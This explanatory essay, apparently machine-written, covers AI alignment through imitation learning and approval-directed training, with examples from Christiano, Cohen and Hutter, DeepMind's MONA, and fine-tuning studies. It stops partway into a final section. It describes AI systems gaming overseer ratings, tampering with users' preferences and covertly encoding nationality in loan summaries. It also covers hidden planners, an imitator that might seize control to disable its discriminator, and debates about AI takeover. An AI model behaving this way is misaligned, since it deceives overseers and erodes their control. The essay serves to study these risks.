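# Whether AI systems trained by iterated imitation or overseer approval stay aligned when imitation is costly

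## Imitation, approval and the costs of each

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Alignment researchers have long distrusted the obvious approach of writing down a goal and training a system to achieve it as well as possible. People rarely manage to write down everything they care about, and a capable system may reach the written goal by means that nobody wanted. Other proposals, many of them from the researcher Paul Christiano in the 2010s, use a person as the standard of good behaviour. The system either copies what the person does or takes the action the person would rate highest. Cotra (2018) writes in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that keeping a system within the range of known human behaviour lowers the risk of misalignment a good deal but also severely limits what the system can do. The safety arguments are simplest when the copy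 is accurate and the person understands what they are judging, but both conditions take a lot of resources to meet.

*Imitation* means training a system to produce the outputs a demonstrator would produce in the same situation. An apprentice baker can imitate the master by shaping each loaf the same way, without a theory of what makes bread good. Imitation is common in machine learning, though it goes by other names. Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?* that object recognisers copy human labellers and translation systems copy human translators.

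The *overseer* is the person, sometimes helped by AI systems, who supplies the demonstrations or ratings. A driving instructor does both when showing a pupil how to turn and then commenting on the pupil's attempt. *Approval* is the rating an overseer gives, or would give after reflection, to a proposed action before anyone knows its results. A homeowner gives approval in this sense by reading the builder's plan and saying yes or no before a wall comes down, rather than waiting to see whether the ceiling holds. Most of the safety argument for approval depends on the rating being given before the results are known.

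*Amplification* makes a stronger but slower overseer by letting a person call on many copies of the current model. Cotra compares this to a chief executive getting far more done in a day by delegating to a team. *Distillation* then trains a faster model to imitate the amplified overseer or to earn its approval. Iterated amplification repeats the two steps, starting each round with the model from the previous one.

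A safe method is *competitive* if it needs few extra resources and performs nearly as well as the unsafe alternative. Few people would buy a non-toxic paint that costs four times as much and peels within a year. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) distinguishes training competitiveness, which is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the method without losing that lead, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. He considers "do nothing" an unacceptable proposal because, although it would not itself cause a catastrophe, it would not change anyone else's plans.

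### Why a faithful copy should be safe

Christiano calls the plain imitator a copycat. Its main attraction, according to *Against mimicry*, one of his Arbital posts on AI control, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do." If the demonstrator would not scheme to take over the world, neither will the copycat, so nobody has to list forbidden acts.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) use this to argue that imitation learning probably won't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept extinction. A system that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation of a human and easy to tell apart from one, whereas training pushes the system towards being indistinguishable from a person. Cohen and Hutter also answer six counterarguments, most of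 which involve a hidden planner, a part of the trained model that pursues its own goal and takes control of the output.

The argument has two limits. First, its conclusion covers extinction but not ordinary harm, such as the mistakes an imitator would make by faithfully copying a careless clerk. Second, it assumes that an advanced imitator will imitate people well. A copy that matches its demonstrator 99.9% of the time is very good by everyday standards, but the argument doesn't cover the other 0.1%.

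### Why advance approval should be safe

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that a personal assistant rewarded for how satisfied its user ends up may learn to change the user, for instance by nudging them towards simpler preferences or a habit of giving high marks. If each action is instead scored before it is taken, the assistant gains nothing by changing the user. Byrnes (2026), following the researcher Abram Demski, explains in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* that the human must score the plan "brainwash the human" before any brainwashing has happened, and will score it low.

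In the simplest version that Uesato and colleagues describe, the agent sends the supervisor a text description of a proposed action and waits for a score before acting, so an action that would corrupt the scoring is scored before it can do so. They consider this impractical because a person has to be involved at every step, and they propose a substitute. The agent draws two actions independently from the same policy (its rule for choosing actions in each situation), carries out one, and learns only from the supervisor's score for the other. If the action it carries out inflates the scores, it raises the score of whichever action is under review, so on average no action is favoured. The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score in a given state by the same amount, but they concede that many realistic kinds of tampering do not. They also assume that the user knows the environment well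 enough to give accurate approval.

An overseer who approves actions in advance can still be fooled. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) present a Google DeepMind method that trains an agent one step at a time on an overseer's forecast of how useful each action will be. They prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to control the present rating, for example by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well. Gaming the overseer means earning a high rating through a flaw in the evaluation, and chatbots that tell users what they want to hear already do a mild form of it.

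The rater must also forecast the result rather than measure it. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise loan applications and a second, frozen model decide on each loan from the summary. When they replaced the rater's forecast with the measured result of that decision, the first model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, even though the decision was supposed to ignore nationality.

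The safety argument for imitation requires an overseer who can do the task, while the argument for approval requires one who can judge it. Judging is often easier, so an approval-directed agent can in principle do better than its overseer would have done. But an action goes ahead only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the quality of the decisions as limited to the lesser of their abilities.

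### Supervised learning and reinforcement learning

In supervised learning, developers collect situations paired with the right output, and training makes those outputs more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the system tries outputs of its own and receives a number called the reward, and training changes the system to increase that reward. Both methods need a training signal. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A script can keep score in a game, but a person has to judge whether a car is driving "well". A training signal for designing a transit system is even harder to get, because no single person can judge the result reliably.

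The update rules show how close the two methods are. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a system with parameters $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ for the size of each adjustment. Supervised learning on a demonstrator's action $a^*$ makes the change

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid s),$$

and the simplest form of RL makes the change

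$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, r \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $a$ is an action the system chose and $r$ is the reward that followed. The first rule pulls the system towards a fixed example. The second can take it anywhere the reward is high, including to actions no person would have thought of. When the Go program AlphaGo played its 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol, top players took it for a blunder, and it turned out to be brilliant. But Go has a perfectly specified reward. Where the reward is flawed, the same freedom lets a system find the flaws.

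Ordinary RL maximises a sum of present and future rewards, $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, in which the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards matter. Approval can use the same method with $\gamma = 0$, as Uesato and colleagues do. The agent is then trained to maximise only the rating of its next action, so later consequences count only if the overseer anticipates them when rating.

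Current language models go through both kinds of training. They first learn by imitation, predicting the next word in a vast body of mostly human text. Developers then apply RL with rewards from ratings or automatic checks. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) states that all current cutting-edge language models are RL agents with a penalty for straying from the purely predictive model. It is hard to verify that this is true of all of them, because laboratories publish so few complete training recipes, but the two stages are standard practice.

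### KL divergence

A penalty for straying needs a measure of distance. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a clerk pays 90% of refund requests and refuses 10%, and a bad copy decides by tossing a coin, the divergence of the clerk from the copy is $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. The divergence falls to about 0.01 nats for a copy that pays 85% of requests, and to zero for a perfect copy.

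The order matters, since putting the coin-tossing copy first and the clerk second gives about 0.51. Training on demonstrations in effect reduces the version with the demonstrator first, which grows when the copy neglects something the demonstrator does. The penalty on language models normally uses the version with the trained model first, which grows when the model does things the original rarely does. It becomes infinite if the model ever does something to which the original gives zero probability.

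KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a copy makes a rare but disastrous error far more often than the original. If the clerk sends a refund to the wrong account once in a million times and a copy does so once in a hundred, the divergence with the copy first is only about 0.08 nats. That is roughly a sixth of the coin-tosser's, although the copy misdirects refunds ten thousand times as often as the clerk. If safety depends on rare events, the copy has to match the clerk far more closely than a seemingly good average requires.

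### Four meanings of "costly"

The most obvious burden is human time, since someone has to give each demonstration or rating. Byrnes estimates that a literal human judge inside an advanced agent's planning would have to make billions or trillions of evaluations. Christiano proposes having the agent predict what the overseer would say after a few hours' thought, so that the overseer doesn't have to spend most of those hours. A learned model of the overseer then does the judging, and Byrnes worries about what happens where the model and the real person disagree.

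Making a model accurate enough for the safety argument to apply also takes training data and compute. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei trained models on toy problems such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Supervised learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Learning only how an expert splits a question into simpler ones took tens of thousands, and this reduction makes amplification attractive. The "expert" in these experiments was a hand-written program, so the ratio may not carry over to human experts and messier work. Hubinger notes that repeated imitation of an amplified overseer reaches its theoretical limit only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so arguments about that limit describe a system nobody can train.

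Running the copied process is also expensive, however good the copy. If a person consults ten assistants, each of whom consults ten more, and so on through six levels, a direct copy of that arrangement does the work of 1,111,111 people for every question. Distillation is largely meant to avoid this expense by training a model to give the answer directly, without the tree of assistants. Some of the computation moves into training. In the toy experiments, generating targets with the amplified system roughly doubled the computation per question.

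The capacity gap is a different problem, because no practical model can match the demonstrator, however many examples it is trained on. If a beginner violinist cannot play a fast passage as the soloist does, they can play it slowly or leave notes out, and the instruction to copy the soloist does not specify which. Christiano expects most realistic systems to be in this position in any rich domain. A naive measure of closeness can then favour copying the demonstrator's failures, if those are the part the system can reproduce.

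Reducing the resources needed for imitation tends to shift work onto the overseer. A demonstrator only has to act, but an overseer who rates a more capable system must be able to learn what the system knows that bears on its action. This requirement is called informed oversight, and predicting the ratings more accurately does not satisfy it. For any scheme of this kind, we therefore need to ask what replaces accurate imitation when it takes too many resources, and what must then be true of the overseer.

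## A copycat that cannot match its demonstrator

In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano argues that copying a person no longer guarantees safety once the copy is imperfect. His main concern is that the system may be unable to do what the person does, however well it predicts their behavior. He gives little weight to the more obvious objections. A person lacks a robot's sensors and arms, but they can operate the robot by remote control, so that their commands have the same format as the robot's own. If they are clumsy at it, an AI system can handle the basic movements, and the robot can learn to imitate the person and that system together. Predicting a person may also seem a roundabout way to get work done, but a predictor can run a planning algorithm when it predicts that the person will plan.

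### The best way to copy a block-stacker

In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds on 95% of attempts, in about 3 seconds, and on the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does. Anyone who wants stacked blocks would choose the slow method, but under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot should knock the pile over every time.

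Christiano names three such definitions but doesn't work out what each implies. Suppose we want the robot to do the same thing as the person as often as possible. A robot that always fails matches the person on the 5% of attempts where the person fails, while one that always stacks slowly never matches, because the person never takes 10 seconds.

Or suppose we want the smallest KL divergence, with the robot's behaviour first. For the robot that always fails, this is

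$$1 \cdot \ln \frac{1}{0.05} = \ln 20 \approx 3.0 \text{ nats}.$$

For a robot that ever stacks slowly it is infinite, because the person's probability of doing so is zero.

We could also measure how easily a discriminator, a system that guesses who made an attempt, can tell the two apart. It watches one attempt, which is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's. If the robot always fails, the discriminator's best strategy is to answer "person" after a fast stack and "robot" after a collapse. It is then wrong only when the person fails, so it is right 97.5% of the time. If the robot always stacks slowly, the discriminator is right 100% of the time.

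This last test is less decisive than Christiano implies. The best discriminator would be right 97.5% of the time against the robot that always fails, and also against one that fails on 5% of attempts and stacks slowly on the rest, so the two robots tie on accuracy. If the discriminator is also scored on its confidence, which is the usual way to train one, the robot that always fails does better, because the demonstrator could have caused a collapse but only the robot stacks slowly.

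The robot that always fails is only doing what the person did once in twenty attempts, so in a sense the safety guarantee still holds. With blocks, the result is merely useless. But an imitation of a nurse that could reproduce only her dosing errors would be dangerous, even though it would also stay within the range of her behaviour.

### Would a good predictor avoid this?

Michael Cohen, of Cohen and Hutter, doesn't see why approximately optimal prediction would fall short. His objective is the KL divergence with the human's distribution first, the version that training on demonstrations reduces. He thinks the imitator will learn every human ability it is able to learn. If we would rather it just get the blocks stacked, he thinks we are wishing for safe general AI and no longer talking about imitation.

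Reversing the divergence doesn't help the robot. With the person first, the divergence is infinite for every robot that never stacks fast, so it can't rank them. To get a ranking, we can suppose that the robot manages a fast stack by luck once in a thousand attempts. If it fails on all the others, the divergence is about 6.36 nats. If it stacks slowly on nearly all of them and fails once in a thousand, the divergence is about 6.71, so the robot that nearly always fails counts as the better imitator. No demonstration contains slow stacking, so giving it probability doesn't reduce the divergence. Cohen is right that the imitator learns all it can, but in this example the failures are nearly all it can learn. He accepts that an imitator with too few samples, or a bad approximation to optimal prediction, could fail in this way. The disagreement is about how often capable imitators will be in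 that position.

If a slow arm were the only problem, remote control would solve it, because the demonstrator would be using the same slow arm. But a robot can also fail to match the demonstrator because its model is too small, because it has too little data, or because training got stuck in a local optimum (a solution that no small change improves). It may have learned its movements by playing on its own and never encountered anything like the person's method. More data or a better training run would fix some of these problems. Model size is harder to fix in iterated amplification, and Christiano says this is the case he mostly had in mind. The demonstrator gets stronger every round, so at some point the model will be too small to match it, even if accurately imitating a single person turns out to be practical.

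### Changing the measure of closeness

All three definitions treat slow success and fast success as simply different, so an obvious repair is to use a measure that counts them as similar, such as the Wasserstein distance. Someone first assigns a distance to each pair of outcomes. The Wasserstein distance is then the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a fast success is 1 away from a slow one, and either is 10 away from a failure. The robot that always fails then scores 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, while the robot that always stacks slowly scores 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45, which makes it a much closer match to the demonstrator.

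However, a robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails the other 5% does better still, at 0.95. Even the repaired measure favours knocking the pile over once in twenty attempts, because it still measures imitation. The repair also works only because whoever set the penalties had already decided that a collapse matters much more than a delay. That is easy to judge for someone who knows what stacked blocks are for, but two written answers can differ in thousands of ways, and it's much less clear how anyone would set a penalty for each.

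Robots that learn from video face a version of this problem. In *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave simulated robots one video of each task, in which the demonstrator moved at a different pace, for instance by pausing before picking up a tool. A common method uses the Wasserstein distance to match frames of the robot's attempt to frames of the video. It ignores order, so a robot that does the steps backwards can earn the same reward as one that does them properly. Dynamic time warping keeps the order, but a robot can earn a high reward by waiting at an early step until just before the end. Huey and colleagues rewarded the robot for reaching the final frame after covering all the earlier ones in order, however long that took. On ten manipulation tasks, robots trained this way averaged 0.50 of the expert's return, compared with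 0.11 for the best frame-matching method. This reward treats order as important and pace as irrelevant, which suits assembly work but would not suit a robot learning to play the drums.

As a fallback, Christiano suggests that the system could infer what the person was trying to achieve and pursue that, or maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He considers this kind of maximisation sensible, and the only response that researchers really understood when he was writing. But a system that searches for high scores may find actions that nobody would have taken, which imitation was supposed to prevent, so he also looked for a way to fix direct imitation.

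### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposes that the person carry out the task in a way the AI system can copy. He describes this as a game with three players. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system that has to learn the task, and Eva is another AI system that looks at their work and guesses which of them did each piece.

In each round Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, which might be to write an explanation of a given quality. Training rewards Eva for guessing correctly and Arthur for passing as Hugh. Nobody tells Arthur what the task is for. Hugh must complete the task every time, and within that limit he tries to pass as Arthur. The game goes on until one of them is stuck.

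The set-up builds on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces, say, images, and a second learns to tell them from real photographs. Unlike the photographs, Hugh can make the first network's job easier.

In the block-stacking example, Eva would soon learn to recognise Hugh by his speed. Hugh isn't allowed to fail, so he has to slow down to 10 seconds and discard any attempt that collapses. The demonstrator now stacks slowly, which Arthur can copy. Nobody had to set a penalty for slowness, because Hugh traded speed for reliability according to his own sense of what counts as finishing the job.

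This method can teach Arthur only what lies in the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection cannot move at all. To define this precisely, imagine that Eva sorts all the ways of completing a task into a set $H$, which she attributes to Hugh, and a set $A$, which she attributes to Arthur. The intersection can do the task if Eva cannot learn any sorting for which both of these hold:

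- Hugh cannot learn to complete the task by a method in $A$.
- Arthur cannot learn to complete the task by a method in $H$.

Christiano argues for this definition by supposing that Arthur still fails when training ends. Hugh always succeeds, and by assumption Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell Hugh from Arthur using a sorting of the kind just described. The argument therefore depends on Eva's ability to recognise success. If she can't tell a sound explanation from a plausible but wrong one, Arthur can pass as Hugh without having learned the task.

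### The star in the video game

A similar method already existed. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano compares his game to an algorithm that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. A classifier in Eva's role learns to separate the expert's behaviour from every strategy the learner has tried so far. The learner then uses reinforcement learning to find a strategy that the classifier attributes to the expert. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show that this amounts to minimising

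$$\left\| \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[f] \, \right\|_2,$$

where $f$ is a list of measured features, such as the score in a game or the number of stars collected, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the discounted total a player can expect of each. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the learner could do as well as the human on any reward built from these features, so their expert never needed to adapt.

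Christiano illustrates what happens without that assumption with a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't learn how to. Eva may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The learner then spends its time trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by playing differently. If the human and the learner were meeting halfway, the human would look at Eva's rule, stop collecting stars and keep scoring points in other ways. Eva would then learn a new rule from the new play, and the process would repeat.

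If Eva tracks features more closely, the star problem gets worse, because she has more ways to tell the learner from Hugh and Hugh has more habits to give up. Ho and Ermon prove that if the classifier can be any function, with no restrictions, the learner's best strategy is to match the expert exactly in every combination of situation and action. With a limited number of demonstrations, the learner would then have to avoid everything the expert did not happen to do in them.

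Hugh therefore needs to understand what gives him away. With a simple linear classifier, he could read the coefficients. With a complicated one, he would need detailed feedback, explanations from Eva, or AI assistants that help him pass as Arthur. In a game, for example, he could tell an AI-controlled character which point to move to, so that the fine movements no longer look human.

All this takes a lot of Hugh's time. Christiano hopes that a sufficiently strong learner could predict how the game would turn out and would seldom need to play it. Arthur's action would usually go ahead. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspects a mistake, the process would pause before the action took effect. Hugh would study the situation with Eva's help and produce his own action, without seeing Arthur's at any point. Eva would then guess which action was whose, and Arthur would gain a point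 if she was wrong and lose one if she was right. Arthur would choose every action as if it would face this test.

### Is it the worst of both worlds?

Christiano presented meeting halfway as a way to combine the advantages of imitation and approval. Cohen thinks it is more like the worst of both worlds, or at least no better than imitation. He is right that a single round can't teach Arthur anything that Hugh can't do. In the walking and crawling case it teaches nothing, although Hugh and Arthur could each have crossed the room. Christiano agrees that the intersection may be weak and relies on repeated amplification to compensate. He is less confident about this than about the equivalent process for approval-directed agents.

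Meeting halfway does improve on plain imitation in the cases it was designed for. Under plain imitation, the robot knocks over blocks and the game-player chases stars. With meeting halfway, the robot stacks the blocks slowly and the game-player gets a decent score. The extra work doesn't help if Arthur can already match Hugh, but it does help when Arthur can do the job in some way that Hugh is able and willing to adopt. A more serious worry is that this condition may rarely be met in a rich domain, where a capable Eva will nearly always find some trivial difference between Arthur and Hugh, such as a habit of punctuation, and Hugh has to remove every one.

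The argument for safety is that Hugh does all the planning towards a goal, while Arthur only tries to win a guessing game. Hugh would be very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so Eva can treat a catastrophic action as evidence that Arthur chose it, which gives Arthur a reason to avoid it. But Eva has to recognise the catastrophe in advance, so the scheme still needs informed oversight. Cohen also worried that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world in order to shut Eva off. He withdrew this concern for current adversarial networks, where the generator has no information about the discriminator except the updates to its own parameters, but thought the incentive might return in other designs.

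### Answers that contain more than the model knows

Something like the block-stacking problem arises when developers fine-tune language models on answers written by people. The person writing a good answer knows the facts or has looked them up, but the model may not have learned them. It can then easily reproduce the answer's confident tone and level of detail, but not the knowledge behind them. Several researchers have suspected that this training teaches models to guess.

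Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested this on a small model, Qwen 3 4B. They used another model to break each training answer into claims and write five questions about every factual claim. The base model answered each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a correct answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. By this standard, the base model knew about 79% of the factual claims in a set of 3,468 answers.

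They then trained three versions on the same prompts, with 1,777 ordinary answers and 302 refusals each. The only intended difference was whether all, half or none of the remaining factual claims were known. They asked each version for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The numbers of unsupported claims below are calculated from the other columns.

| Known claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
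|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

The refusals are the most informative result. All three versions saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the one trained on fully known claims refused often afterward. A natural explanation is that its training answers contained only claims it knew, while the other two learned from many examples to answer even when they didn't know. Most of the damage already appears when half the claims are known.

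The cautious version also gave fewer correct facts in total, so part of its better record comes from declining hard questions. Becker and colleagues also couldn't keep the training answers equal in length. Those with only known claims averaged 16.5 claims, while those with no known claims averaged 12.6. On a second test, with 500 entities from many fields, the shares of supported claims were closer together, at 84.7%, 78.7% and 79.0%.

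Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before this training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. It didn't fall when they left the new facts out.

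Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some of the places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million invented places, the realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. This suggests that new facts overwrite similar old ones, because the form of the new facts shouldn't matter if the model were merely learning to answer regardless of what it knows. The researchers cut the 15-point drop to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting from the output probabilities of an earlier snapshot of itself, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

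This is good evidence about forgetting, but it is weak evidence about guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right, so their test contains no questions on which an honest model would have said "I don't know". A model that had learned to guess whenever it didn't know the answer could still score perfectly. Interference also poorly explains the gap between 214 refusals and 4. Fine-tuning probably causes both forgetting and guessing. So far, only one controlled comparison, on one small model, isolates the effect of the share of known claims in realistic instruction data.

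### Demonstrations made to fit the learner

Removing the claims a model doesn't know is a way of meeting it halfway, since the demonstrator gives up the facts the learner can't reproduce. Developers now do something similar with reasoning. When a small model learns mathematics from a large one, the large model's solutions may be correct but too unlike anything the small model would write. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, have the large model write several corrections of the small model's mistakes. They discard those with a wrong final answer and aim for

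$$\hat\tau = \underset{\tau \,\in\, \text{correct}}{\arg\max} \; \pi_S(\tau \mid q),$$

the correct solution $\tau$ to problem $q$ that the small model $\pi_S$ would be most likely to produce. In practice they score only the first eight sentences after the small model's first error, because once it is back on track the rest tends to look easy whichever solution they choose. The rule is very close to Hugh's instructions, which were to complete the task and, within that limit, to look like Arthur. They report better average accuracy than competing methods on five mathematics benchmarks, for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

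*TraceForge* (2026) comes even closer to the original game. It keeps the teacher's answer but replaces the teacher's reasoning with reasoning from a generator trained on examples from the student's model family. A critic in Eva's role learns to tell the generated reasoning from the family's genuine reasoning.

How well a demonstration fits the learner can matter more than how capable the demonstrator is. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), models learned better from their own reasoning than from that of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), models of up to 9 billion parameters often learned more from model-written solutions than from correct human ones, even when all the model-written solutions ended in wrong answers. Rewording the human solutions to sound more like the model also helped. Correctness still mattered, though. Many of the wrong solutions contained sound steps, and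 performance fell steadily as the researchers added errors.

Training a model on answers it can reproduce does not by itself improve its factual accuracy. Becker and colleagues also trained a model on answers that the base model had written, which it could certainly reproduce. Only 34% of the claims in its biographies were supported, compared with 36% after ordinary fine-tuning. The figure rose to 42% when they first checked the self-written answers against Wikipedia and removed whatever they couldn't confirm. In Christiano's game, Hugh's obligation to complete the task serves the same purpose as this check. In mathematics, an answer key can enforce that obligation with little effort. Without a key or an encyclopaedia, the overseer has to judge whether an easier demonstration still completes the task.

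## What an accurate imitation of a person would cost

Demonstrators wouldn't have to simplify anything for a model that could copy people accurately. In 2019 Michael Cohen asked whether accurate copies of ordinary people could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, by which he meant an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work) with goals that conflict with human survival. That job might otherwise seem to need a dangerous AGI. The researcher Wei Dai replied that safe copies would probably be harder to make than a dangerous AGI, and so might arrive too late to help.

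### A household at a keyboard

Cohen would put a group of people in a house with a computer. They would take turns looking at images, videos and messages and typing responses, so that everyone gets time off. A learning algorithm would search for the policy that best explains their typing. Once the policy predicted their typing well enough, developers would freeze it and run many copies of it, much faster than human thought. The copies might monitor computers, write code, hack, send phishing emails, manage other copies or earn money for more hardware.

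He was fairly sure that 7 billion copies would be enough, since about one could watch each person on Earth, and he thought he might be persuaded that a thousand would do. He expected the operators to keep the copies in check, because the operators would control everything the copies saw and could reward them at almost no expense. Dai wasn't convinced, and worried about what that much power would do to the operators' values. But most of their dispute was about whether anyone could afford the copies in time.

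### Is a safe imitator harder to build than an agent?

Dai argues that many designs would count as a general intelligence, but few would behave enough like a particular group of people to be as safe as those people are. He expects that finding one of those few will take more compute, more research or both. Cohen thinks this compares an untrained system with a trained one, and that before any training, a general prediction algorithm seems no harder to find than a general agent, since an intelligent agent needs prediction as one of its parts. Neither has a way to count designs, so this part of the argument depends mostly on which systems you compare.

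The argument about data is harder to answer. Dai expects developers to find AGI by a crude method, such as gradient descent (adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors) or simulated evolution. The crude stage doesn't need data specifically about people, because the AGI it produces learns efficiently and can learn what it needs to know about people by observing them. An imitator has to learn about people during the crude stage, so it needs far more recordings of them, which are expensive.

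Cohen replies that the crude stage could equally produce an efficient predictor, which would then need few recordings. Dai asks how anyone would then know that this predictor, which nobody designed or understands, behaves like a person in situations unlike the recordings. Cohen agrees that he wouldn't use a predictor produced by something like simulated evolution. He is less worried about ordinary supervised learning, where the system affects the world only through its predictions and training keeps those close to the truth.

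Dai also thinks an imitator would waste effort on details irrelevant to the task, such as a person's characteristic slips, or the way a picture can trigger a memory that changes their next decision. An agent pursuing a goal can ignore these details unless they help it reach that goal. He suspects this is partly why RL agents tend to reach human level at multiplayer video games before imitators do.

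Cohen answers that a predictor only has to model people in the situations that actually come up. If the household is checking a video for anything suspicious, the predictor doesn't need to know how the same people would run a spy ring. An agent choosing between plans, however, has to work out how people would respond even to plans it never carries out. In the games, an agent that trains against copies of itself gets a model of its opponents without having to learn one separately, but it wouldn't have that advantage against the rest of humanity.

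Cohen also expects an imperfect predictor to get the quirks wrong before it gets the task wrong, because the task explains most of what people do, so the waste should be small. The small model that Becker and colleagues fine-tuned is a reason not to rely on this, since it seems to have learned the habit of answering more easily than the knowledge behind the answers.

Dai mainly worries that dangerous agents will come before accurate imitations of people, because an AGI could be bad at predicting people and still be good enough at other things to kill them. Cohen doubts this because taking over the world requires anticipating how people would respond and what would make them suspicious. He thinks the agent and the imitator both have to model the strategic part of human thinking, and the agent also has to plan. Planning against opponents is, in general, among the hardest problems that a computer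 with a reasonable amount of memory can solve.

Cohen uses $h$ for the time an ideal agent needs to learn to predict people and $d$ for the extra time it needs to take over. An ideal imitator needs only about $h$, so with equal computing power it is ready before the agent can take over if $d$ is greater than zero. A careful team with more computing power than its reckless rivals gets a longer lead. The plan then depends on whether the team can run enough copies of the imitator during that lead.

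Dai granted the point about strategy for the sake of argument, but replied that a safe imitator must also get human values right, whereas a dangerous agent only needs to know that people would resist it. Cohen thought moderate errors in values would be tolerable, because only an extreme error would turn a model of a normal person into one of somebody indifferent to human life. Dai also pointed out that the reckless team needn't wait until $h$ to profit, because it could sell an agent for jobs that don't involve modelling people and spend the income on more computers. Cohen called this a good point. By the end Dai was still "pretty skeptical", though no more than of other approaches to AI safety, and he thought the idea might belong in a portfolio of them.

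Most of these disagreements are empirical, and language models have since provided evidence on some of them. Developers trained models to predict text that people had already written for other reasons, and the models became broadly competent. Building a roughly human-like imitator therefore didn't require recording households or waiting for some other kind of AGI. This fits Cohen's expectations better than Dai's.

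It's less encouraging for Cohen's plan. Developers went on to use the predictors as a starting point for RL, so the resources used for imitation also gave a head start to anyone who wanted to build an agent. And a model that has learned from millions of writers isn't an accurate copy of any of them. We can learn little from its success about the resources needed to turn a convincing imitation into one accurate enough to be safe, and nothing about the size of $d$.

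### Copying exactly is harder than doing better

Dai took the idea that accurate imitation would take a lot of resources from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that copying someone exactly is generally harder than outdoing them. For example, building a Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku would be easier than building one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. Similarly, people are much smarter than pocket calculators but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

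On this view, a perfect imitator of a person needs all of that person's abilities in addition to its own, so it must already be extremely powerful. Dangerous AGI might then be possible well before perfect imitation is. Anyone who built the imitator would also be relying on a powerful system that they had no independent reason to trust. Cohen and Hutter reject the usual reason for distrust, which is that the imitator might contain a hidden planner, but even if they are right, the imitator is no easier to build.

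How safe a less accurate copy of a person is depends on how it differs from that person. Yudkowsky would largely trust a copy of Christiano that differed only in being 5 IQ points less clever. He wouldn't trust a copy that merely passes for human, because it could have any harmful feature that a human examiner can't detect.

Christiano agrees that perfect imitation isn't plausible and says his approach doesn't depend on it. He wants copies whose mistakes make them less competent but not dangerous, watched by an overseer who understands what they are doing. When Yudkowsky objected that one scheme would slow the system down a millionfold, Christiano replied that even a tenfold slowdown would be almost hopeless.

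### Two ways to train an imitator

An imitator of people has to produce complex outputs, such as written answers and pictures. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes two ways to train such an imitator.

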